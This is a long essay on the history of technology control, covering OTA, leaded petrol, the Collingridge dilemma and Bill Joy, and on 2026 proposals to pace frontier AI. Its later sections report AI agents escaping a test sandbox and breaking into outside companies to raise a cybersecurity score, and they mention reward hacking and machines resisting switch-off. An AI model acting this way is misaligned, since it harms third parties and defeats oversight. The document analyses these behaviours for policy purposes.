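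A study of lie detectors shows what the office could do. In 1983 the Reagan administration planned to use polygraph tests much more widely, to find officials who leaked secrets and to screen employees. A House committee asked the office whether the tests worked. The staff reviewed existing research, including ten field studies of criminal investigations. On average, examiners had correctly identified about 86 per cent of the guilty but also judged about 19 per cent of the innocent to be lying.

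The office found very little research on screening, where nearly everyone tested is innocent. If ten out of a thousand employees had leaked secrets and the average rates from the criminal cases applied, examiners would catch eight or nine of the leakers and wrongly accuse about 190 of their colleagues.

The administration suspended its plan for leak investigations in early 1984. Supporters of a 1988 law that stopped most private employers from using lie detectors also cited the study, although unions had campaigned against the tests for years and many states already restricted them. The study probably improved the decision, but it came too late to be an early warning, because American police had been using polygraphs since the 1920s.

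### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was an easy target for cuts. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes the Senate Republican Policy Committee's argument that the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, could probably take over many of OTA's duties. Others had complained for years that OTA duplicated existing work and that its reports took too long and were sometimes biased. The office closed on 29 September 1995. Its farewell publication, *The OTA Legacy*, replied that OTA had offered deeper and more technical analysis than its sister agencies.

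The office received $21.3 million in its last full year, about fourteen dollars for every million the federal government spent. Closing it could not save much but let Congress show that it was willing to cut its own budget.

The complaint about slowness is more serious when a technology changes quickly. A two-year study may come too late for the vote on a bill but still arrive long before a technology has spread, if spreading takes about twenty years, as it did for many of the inventions in the 1937 report. But if important new versions appear every few months, the study will also be out of date on the technology by the time it is finished.

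Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, but it has not funded the office again. It gave some of the work to its auditors at the Government Accountability Office, who produced sixteen technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service. The old office had produced about 750 publications, though that figure includes background papers and workshop proceedings.

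### The dilemma of control

Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) begins from the claims that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life, and that by the time people discover the bad ones, the technology is often so much a part of the economy and society that it is extremely difficult to control. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, in a passage quoted in Nordmann's *A forensics of wishing* (2010). Once the need is apparent, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming".

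In what became known as the Collingridge dilemma, people who try to control a technology early may stop a harmless one or aim at the wrong danger. If they wait, they will know more but will have to overcome everything that others have since built around the technology, a problem Collingridge called entrenchment. Entrenchment is a broader form of the dependence that Samuel Butler described in *Erewhon*, because it includes factories, skills and habits as well as people who would starve without the machines.

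The dilemma applies directly to Butler's advice to check the machines' advance "while we can still check it". His fictional author saw that this chance would pass, but he didn't consider that while the advance is still easy to check, nobody can know whether to check it.

We can't use rapid improvement and growing dependence to decide which technologies to stop, because many useful things, including medicines and the electricity supply, have shown both. This weakens an answer he could have given, that these two signs are reason enough to stop even when people don't know exactly what a machine will do. The Erewhonians avoided choosing between technologies by forbidding all invention, so they also lost its benefits.

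Like Butler's argument from dependence, the dilemma doesn't require fast change. But it gets worse when a technology spreads faster while its harms take as long as ever to appear, and worse still when lawmaking is slow. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) therefore pairs the dilemma with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change.

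### Lead in petrol

Lead in petrol was one of Collingridge's examples of entrenchment. In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead prevented engine knock, which occurs when fuel in a cylinder ignites too soon. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would collect in busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked about the danger, Midgley replied that the company had considered it seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He was confident that the average street would be almost free of lead.

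About a dozen workers who made the lead compound added to petrol died within months, and the Public Health Service held a one-day conference in 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. A committee of experts then found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. For several decades, almost all the research came from the industry or from scientists it paid.

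The most influential of them, Robert Kehoe, thought lead was harmful only above 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood. McEvoy (1979), in *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead*, a thesis that Collingridge supervised, explains how other scientists came to doubt this. Kehoe had found up to 15 micrograms in Mexican villagers living far from any industrial source. He took their levels to be natural and therefore safe, and people in British cities, with 10 to 25, were not far above them. Another scientist, Clair Patterson, calculated that the natural level should be about 0.2. If he was right, the city dwellers had 50 to 125 times the natural level of lead in their blood.

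Even that would not have proved that ordinary levels of lead did harm. McEvoy concluded that the government would have to decide "in a state of almost complete ignorance", because waiting for proof might allow irreversible damage to children. He couldn't calculate the benefit of removing lead, so he compared the cost of each method per microgram reduction in blood lead. The government could then decide whether the cheapest was worth buying as insurance.

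By this time manufacturers had designed engines around leaded petrol, and refiners had built plants around it. The Oxford Lead Symposium quotes a defender who accepted that people would be better off without the lead, but objected that they would then need lower-octane petrol and lower-compression engines. The Conversation's *Leaded petrol is gone* repeats a scientist's remark that it took two years to put lead into petrol and sixty to take it out. Many countries began to phase lead out in the 1970s. The United States finished in 1996 for road vehicles, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

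Late control did work. Children's blood lead fell quickly once there was less lead in the air, although many had already suffered permanent harm.

The first half of the dilemma fits this history less well. Our World in Data dates the first clinical studies showing harm from leaded petrol to 1969, and reports that people had dismissed earlier worries for lack of evidence. That evidence was missing partly because hardly anyone independent of the industry had looked for it. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison, Henderson had predicted what would happen, and refiners could have used alcohol to prevent knock instead. Researchers could have learned much of what was unknown in 1925 at modest cost, before most drivers had bought a car that needed the new fuel.

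### Decisions that are cheap to correct

Genus and Stirling observe in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many writers cite the dilemma without engaging much with the rest of his work. Collingridge thought technology could still be controlled despite the dilemma. Rather than rely on better forecasts, he assumed that people would make mistakes and advised them to choose technologies that let them discover and correct those mistakes quickly and cheaply. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost. When nobody knows this cost in advance, he preferred the option with lower fixed costs, because less money would be lost if it were abandoned.

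Suppose planners expect to need 1,000 megawatts of new electricity. They can build one large power station for £1 billion, or ten small ones, one after another, for £120 million each. If the forecast is right, the small stations cost £200 million more. If only half the electricity is needed, the planners can stop after five small stations and spend £600 million, which is £400 million less than the large one. On average, the small stations are cheaper if the chance of this overestimate is more than one in three.

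Collingridge noticed that an overestimate of demand might never come to light. Planners who fear shortages build too much, consumers get used to the plentiful supply and use more, and the high forecast then appears to have been correct. He called this the hedging circle.

He also advised keeping alternatives available. For petrol, that could have meant continuing to produce alcohol fuels and designing engines that ran well without lead. Both would have cost money in the 1920s, but would have made it much easier to stop using lead later.

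Collingridge's advice to keep options open is close to John von Neumann's "long sequence of small, correct decisions", except that Collingridge expected some of the decisions to be wrong. Competition is an obstacle here, as it was for Butler's doubtful factory owner. A company that pays to keep its options open may lose business to one that doesn't, and Collingridge listed competition among the things that make technology hard to control. Governments may have to require flexibility or help to pay for it.

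Collingridge's remedy of keeping decisions easy to reverse works best when the harm is reversible too. Refineries can stop adding lead to petrol, but that does not restore the abilities children have already lost to lead poisoning. Some harms also spread so quickly that late action fails. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that this could happen with AI, in which case better information would arrive too late to be useful. An easy way to switch a machine off also gives no protection if the machine can prevent people from using it.

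### Foreseeable harms and other objections

The main objection to the first half of the dilemma, made in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that a new technology doesn't necessarily bring a new kind of danger. A chemist can work out what will come out of a new engine's exhaust, even though an engineer may not know how popular the engine will be. The article finds that industrial countries have controlled many such risks well. Typically they "put millions of dirty cars on the road first" and cleaned them up afterwards. The article counts this as success only if the environment doesn't suddenly collapse in the meantime.

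The article also disputes Collingridge's view of nuclear power, which he thought showed the dilemma at its worst. It attributes about 35 early deaths to the 1986 Chernobyl accident and projects about 4,000 later cancer deaths, compared with 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power stations in 2010 alone. Engineers knew that a reactor accident could be terrible, so they built in several layers of protection from the start. This is good evidence that people can manage a danger they cannot calculate exactly. But Collingridge also objected that nuclear stations are large, expensive and slow to build, which makes a mistaken decision costly even if nobody is hurt.

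Familiar dangers are easier to manage. The article considers risks harder to manage when they depend on how people respond to an invention, or come from broad and poorly defined capabilities. Both descriptions fit general-purpose computers, and they fit AI even better. Testing a program is not enough to predict what millions of people will use it for.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, point out that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. This makes the dilemma hard to test, because someone can always say afterwards that a successful law came at neither time. They also worry that people who took his criteria seriously might stop developing new technologies at all. His preference for cheap, reversible choices would count against any invention that needs a large investment before anyone can try it, as railways did.

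Nordmann rejects the search for a solution to the dilemma because he thinks there is no right moment when people know a technology's distant results and can still adjust them to their wishes. Societies can instead try something, observe what happens and adjust. Nordmann acknowledges that Collingridge also wanted this kind of continuing control, so the objection applies mainly to those who hope to escape the dilemma through foresight.

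Somebody also has to decide what counts as a mistake. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to take part in the decision, but that he did not explain how to identify them or give them real influence. For example, three large companies had a direct interest in selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, when most of the children it would harm had not been born.

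### The dilemma applied to AI

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because companies keep deploying it in critical infrastructure and other high-stakes settings, where people may recognise a problem only after it has caused serious harm. Collingridge's early and late stages can then overlap. For example, a hospital may reorganise its work around a system while its makers are still discovering how it behaves.

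The paper also argues that the dilemma arises from human decisions and institutions, and so is not a fixed fact about technology. For example, a company can withdraw an AI model within hours if the model runs only on the company's own computers, but it can't get the copies back once it has published the model for anyone to download. Even before regulators know what harm a model might do, they can therefore affect how hard it will be to control. Withdrawal would still be difficult for customers who had come to depend on the model, unless they had kept another way of working.

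*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which assesses how prepared countries are for the possibility that AI systems could have feelings, proposes building the capacity to respond before anyone settles the question. This kind of preparation is separate from restriction, though the dilemma tends to combine them. A government can train experts and decide who would be responsible without yet restricting any machine, and it would lose little if the worry proved mistaken.

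Machine sentience is also a harder case than lead. Collingridge assumed that a technology's bad effects would eventually become apparent, but scientists may never find conclusive evidence about whether a machine feels anything. Waiting could then make AI harder to change without making the decision easier. The proposal to prepare early avoids this problem only if the institutions last until they are needed, and Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, as the World Wide Web was coming into general use.

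## From Bill Joy's proposal to the calls to pace AI

David Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could correct. In 2000 the American computer scientist Bill Joy argued that some coming technologies would leave no time for correction, and that people should give them up before anyone built them. Joy was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system.

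### Machines that copy themselves

In the *Wired* magazine article *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) singled out genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering on the scale of molecules). He feared them mainly because their products might reproduce. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, but one robot can become many.

If a microscopic machine and each of its copies replicate once an hour, there will be about a million after 20 hours, perhaps still too few to notice. After 40 hours there will be more than a trillion. Anyone who waits for visible harm has less than a day to respond. The speed comes from copying, so the machine doesn't need to improve.

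Joy's argument about improvement concerned computers. In an October 1999 talk (*Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*), he predicted that by 2029 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day; the essay gives the date as 2030. That increase requires about twenty doublings, one every eighteen months. Joy had expected chips to reach physical limits around 2010, until a physicist told him that electronics made from single molecules was becoming practical. He thought computers that powerful might make an intelligent robot possible, and that the robot might then make improved copies of itself.

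Joy's forecast for computing power has held up fairly well. At his rate, computers would be about 165,000 times as powerful in 2026 as in 2000. The best graphics chips for home computers now do tens of thousands of times as many calculations a second as a good processor did in 2000. But the gains came from silicon, not molecular electronics, and the molecular "assemblers" he thought quite likely within twenty years do not exist.

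Joy also took seriously a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose crimes he condemned. Kaczynski thought people might rely on machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide", which is Butler's argument from dependence.

Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He wanted inspections like those for weapons treaties, and an oath by which scientists and engineers would refuse to work on the most dangerous technologies. He set no date for resuming the research.

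Joy thought the new technologies were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because building them would take only knowledge, not rare materials or large plants. If a small laboratory is enough, his proposal is also harder to enforce, because inspectors would have no large plants to watch.

### Replies to Joy

Joy dated his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who became one of his main critics. Kurzweil agreed the dangers were real, but he thought that giving up whole fields would deprive sick people of treatments, require a totalitarian government, and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He accepted narrower limits, such as a rule against building nanomachines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

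Kurzweil also pointed to computer viruses, which copy themselves but which defenders had largely kept under control. Joy had partly answered this in his essay, where he wrote that a computer virus at worst disables computers or a network, while a replicating organism or machine could do great damage in the physical world. People can restore a computer from a backup, so the response can come a few days late.

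Another reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had studied the subject for years. The disagreement over narrow limits was smaller than it sounded, as Joy and Kurzweil wrote together in *The New York Times* in 2005 that the US government had been foolish to publish the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

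John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid made a different objection, that Joy had considered technology apart from society. Governments, courts, markets and protest movements redirect inventions as they spread, and public opposition had already slowed genetically modified food. Their point is strong for products that farmers and shoppers must accept, but weaker for something that could escape from a single laboratory. It also depends on society having time to react, which Joy doubted. The protests worked partly because people had warned the public, as Joy was doing.

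### Vernor Vinge and the letter of 2023

Vernor Vinge had argued in 1993 that a ban on machines more intelligent than people could not succeed. Even if every government understood and feared the danger, he wrote, the economic and military advantages of automation were so great that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He said he would be surprised if such machines arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

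This is the problem of Butler's factory owner, applied to whole countries. Vinge went too far in treating it as decisive, since countries did agree to a nuclear test ban in 1963. But a secret computer program is much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who founded an AI company that same year. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

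Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, later supported slowing down but still thought the 2023 proposal made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the question was always "what would you do with the extra time". He argued that the models of 2023 could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying the dangers in them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good objection to a pause meant for laboratory research. It is a weaker objection to a pause meant for passing laws or improving computer security, because neither required a more capable model to study.

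### The proposals of 2026

By 2026 the companies were using AI for a large part of their own research. That June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its training.

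A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures. In a single sentence, as Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* notes, the signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described this as a call to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more exactly that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary.

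The employees did not specify a threshold or a period. Preparation alone would not restrain anyone, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supported the employees in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies and governments would be unable to cooperate in time without it.

Amodei went further on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to taking in outside evaluators.

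On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the law's provisions in detail. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or using one internally. Regulators could block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk. A company that built a much more capable model would have to wait before using it to develop the next one.

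Hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

| Proposal | What people would watch | What would trigger restraint | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Automated AI development | Not stated | Not stated |
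| Amodei, September | Training, safety practices and incidents inside each company | Progress too fast for safety work; no threshold given | Perhaps a year or two gained in all |
| Amodei, November | Risks at the start of training and of internal use | A much more capable model, or capability that rises without matching safety | A 60 to 90 day wait, which an agency could extend; otherwise until safety catches up |
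| Altman and Brockman, November | How well models predict text, with other tests | An agreed level of capability | Until developers show adequate safeguards |

The waiting period is the most specific of these measures. Companies could keep using older models during the wait, so it would not stop research. But if each new model had to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most four to six such steps a year, however fast the machines became. That would prevent the ever-shorter cycles of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, though each step might still be large.

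Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which would allow 26 steps a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and that the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

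### The next models or the present ones

Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, came closest to Butler's fictional author in fearing what the machines were becoming. In September 2026 he judged current models to be low-risk, but put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Butler's author had allowed a hundred thousand years for the danger to develop. Hubinger's figure shows how worried a well-informed person was, but it is a personal estimate with no calculation that others could check.

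That month, Senator Chris Van Hollen based his argument on present harm. According to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), he wrote after OpenAI's security incidents that the company should remove its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, from public use if it could not guarantee the model's safety and monitor it effectively. His demand applied to a model already in use, so it did not depend on anyone training another.

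Amodei used both kinds of evidence. He said he changed his mind because AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He granted that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents, no better behaved but more capable, might take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

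The incident therefore supports restraint in a different way from a knitter's lost wages. The harm it did would justify more secure test environments, and perhaps compensation, but hardly a slower industry. It matters to Amodei's argument because it showed that agents can pursue a goal in ways their makers did not want, and that fault becomes more dangerous as agents rapidly improve. Butler had no such evidence from the steam engines of his day. Faster progress would be much less frightening if engineers could reliably correct the fault, but one incident can't show whether they can.

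The case in the employees' letter depends almost entirely on how fast AI is advancing. Altman and Brockman proposed limits based on the level of machine intelligence, which would apply even if AI reached that level slowly. Pace still matters to their condition for continuing, because people's ability to monitor the machines has to catch up first.

### How to measure the pace

Altman and Brockman used a measure that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki reported the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

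GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability is about 50 per cent, but did not know what they would be. He proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they had, for example, a better way to monitor what models are doing.

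He chose loss because people keep having to replace tests of particular skills as models master them, but they can keep measuring loss for years. He also admitted that companies use different data, that loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, that it doesn't reflect improvements made after the first stage of training, and that nobody knows how low it can go.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI by publishing his own company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's openness and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The third and most serious weakness concerns reinforcement learning, which developers use after the first stage of training. The model practises tasks, and training strengthens whatever earns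 a reward. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored twelve points higher. Kaplan also warned that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize the reward instead of doing what people want.

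OpenAI's own curve shows the same gap over time. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although reasoning models arrived in between. Anyone watching loss alone would have missed most of the progress made in that time.

Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that one could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text worse than its abilities would suggest, so it might stay within the limit. They still think a limit on loss would be good, though less good than other ways to slow AI development.

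A rule that counts only the computation used in training may leave out many new models. The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were each trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law on frontier AI. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose instead limiting all the computing a company uses to make AI more capable. Inspectors would then have to decide which work counts, and Westover and Sheffield would rather they include too much than too little.

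Kaplan preferred to combine several measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from the results of many tests. The best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier. At 14 points a year, that gain would have taken more than four months. A single gain like this is weak evidence of acceleration, because companies choose when to release their models.

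Stronger evidence came from Anthropic's internal data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the data and reported on 5 November that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times. He adds that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate had hardly changed apart from a single jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Kaplan's figures include three unreleased models, the latest of which is well ahead of Fable 5.2.

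Outsiders who want to monitor the pace of AI development depend on what the companies let them see. Anthropic removed much of METR's analysis before publication. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR thought that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic. Pachocki attributed the steep fall in OpenAI's loss mostly to long-term research and investment in computers, and a smaller part to automation. A waiting period before developers are allowed to use new models for research would slow progress from automation much more than progress from long-term research and investment in computers.

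Anthropic has also proposed to track how much of its research Claude leads. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude has led 26 per cent of it since August and taken some part in more than 90 per cent. In one week of July, 6 per cent of the computing for AI research and development went to safety. These figures relate more directly than a single score to whether supervision is keeping up, but Anthropic decides what counts as leading and as safety.

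### Who gains from a slower pace

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI video company, made the case more fully in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Le Pogam argued that companies able to afford many lawyers would write the rules and shut others out. Le Pogam also argued that Amodei had said much about keeping AI under control but had not addressed how to control the officials who could switch it off.

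This is a reasonable fear, because a young company that caught up with the leaders would face costs that the leaders did not face when they were small. But parts of the plan count against the charge. The law would exempt smaller companies. The waiting period would most affect whichever company was ahead, since a company catching up would less often build a model that triggered it. Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause, and neither helps Anthropic. The point about officials is harder to answer, because an agency that can block training could use that power badly or to favour one company.

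Others doubted that Anthropic had given up much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company's shares began trading eleven days before the November essay, that it kept releasing new products on schedule, and that nobody outside could check when training would otherwise have begun. Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and the delay was probably real because a false statement to them would have carried legal risk. But it was short, and only Anthropic decides when it ends.

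### The lead over China

Amodei did not want American companies to slow down by more than their lead over China, because Chinese projects would then pull ahead. He estimated that this lead was rarely more than six to twelve months. He also hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". If China continued at the same speed, these positions would conflict, because a year's delay would use up the whole lead.

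If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese laboratories might slow down too, because they would have less to learn from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not copy and learn from American models. If these figures are right, the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead, but the second estimate is much less certain than the first because it concerns a situation that has never existed.

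It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian put this question to people in Washington who wanted to get further ahead before slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. If every lead seems too small, the policy amounts to never slowing down.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the September essay. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China replied that the idea was a "Cold War playbook". By the end of November, the White House had still taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is a form of monitoring, and both governments may accept monitoring more easily than restraint.

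### The cost of waiting

Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei, who expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About sixty million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a two-month delay would result in about a million more deaths.

That is an upper estimate for a two-month delay in training, because new drugs also need trials, which would take as long as before. But the delay might also prevent a catastrophe. If AI could kill all eight billion people now alive, a delay that reduced the chance of this by one in eight thousand would save a million lives on average. People who share Hubinger's estimate will find such a reduction easy to believe, provided people use the time well, while those who think extinction by AI is practically impossible will count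 only the patients who would die because new drugs came later.

Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. Representative Ro Khanna wanted to ban self-improving AI and make companies criminally liable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, a measure close to the relinquishment Joy proposed.

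Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology's benefits are great, and he thinks people can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wanted him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country and company joined it. Such a pause would remove the objection about authoritarian states but not the other two.

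## What the cases share and whether the argument holds

Butler's fictional author in 1872 and Dario Amodei in 2026 both wanted people to act before machines did much harm. In between, others saw rapid technical change and drew very different conclusions.

| Case | What was fast | How they judged it | Why act early | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler's treatise, 1872 | Machines, compared with human bodies | A thousand years of machines against twenty million of conscious life | People come to depend on machines | End invention, destroy three centuries of improvements |
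| Adams, 1904 | Power from coal | Doubling every ten years | Minds may not keep up, but resistance is futile | Nothing |
| Burroughs, 1927 | Physics and chemistry, compared with morals | No measure | People cannot yet use the new powers safely | Close laboratories for ten years |
| Ogburn, 1937 | Inventions, compared with laws | Decades from invention to wide use | Laws take decades to adjust | A permanent watch on inventions |
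| Von Neumann, 1955 | Weapons, energy, computers | Computing capacity nearly doubling every year | Defenders may have no time to respond | Case-by-case decisions, no bans |
| Wiener, 1960 | Learning machines | Hours of practice needed to beat their programmers | Criticism may come too late | Examine purposes and consequences first |
| Good, 1965 | Machines that design machines | No measure | People need help against other dangers | Build one soon, and keep it docile |
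| Collingridge, 1980 | Speed not essential | No measure | Change becomes expensive | Technologies that are cheap to correct |
| Joy, 2000 | Computers and self-copying technologies | A millionfold gain in thirty years | Nobody can recall the copies | Relinquishment |
| Amodei, 2026 | AI | Capability tests and company data | Safety work and governments fall behind | Outside evaluators, waiting periods |

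The speed people measured did not determine what they proposed. Butler's author had very little data and wanted the most drastic remedy. Von Neumann's computers doubled in capacity about ten times as often as Adams's coal power, yet von Neumann opposed bans. Only Butler's author, Burroughs, Joy and Amodei asked anyone to stop or slow down, and the first two proposals were probably not serious. Setting out all the assumptions behind the argument from pace helps show where these people disagreed.

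### The argument in five premises

1. Machines will go on improving at something like their present rate. Adams offered coal figures for this and von Neumann offered computers. Good gave a reason to expect it, that better machines could design better machines. Mill expected growth to end in a stationary state.
2. At some later level machines will be dangerous, even if they are harmless now. Butler's author feared rule by machines, von Neumann nuclear war and Joy escaping copies. Arthur Samuel denied the premise for computers, because he thought people would have to understand an intelligent machine before they could build it.
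3. People need a long time to respond, or responding costs more the longer they wait. Ogburn's forty-year delay in accident law supports the first half, and Butler on dependence supports the second. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who answered Joy, trusted society to redirect inventions as they spread.
4. People can read the warning signs in time. Ogburn thought so, because inventions usually take decades to spread. The Collingridge dilemma denies it, and Turing's remarks suggest that machine thinking might give little sign of itself until late.
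5. Restraint can work. The test ban of 1963 is some evidence for this. Adams, Vernor Vinge and Good in his old age all denied it, and von Neumann denied it for bans on particular technologies.

Few people in the table need all five premises. Burroughs's holiday would have stopped every physics and chemistry laboratory, so it didn't require anyone to read signs. Ogburn needed the signs but not restraint, since he wanted laws to change faster. Refuting one premise therefore defeats only some of these proposals.

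If all five premises are true, people could prevent the harm, but they would have to begin before it appeared. The conclusion that they should restrain machines requires a sixth premise, that prevention is worth what people would give up for it. Butler's author mostly took this for granted.

### A model of the response lag

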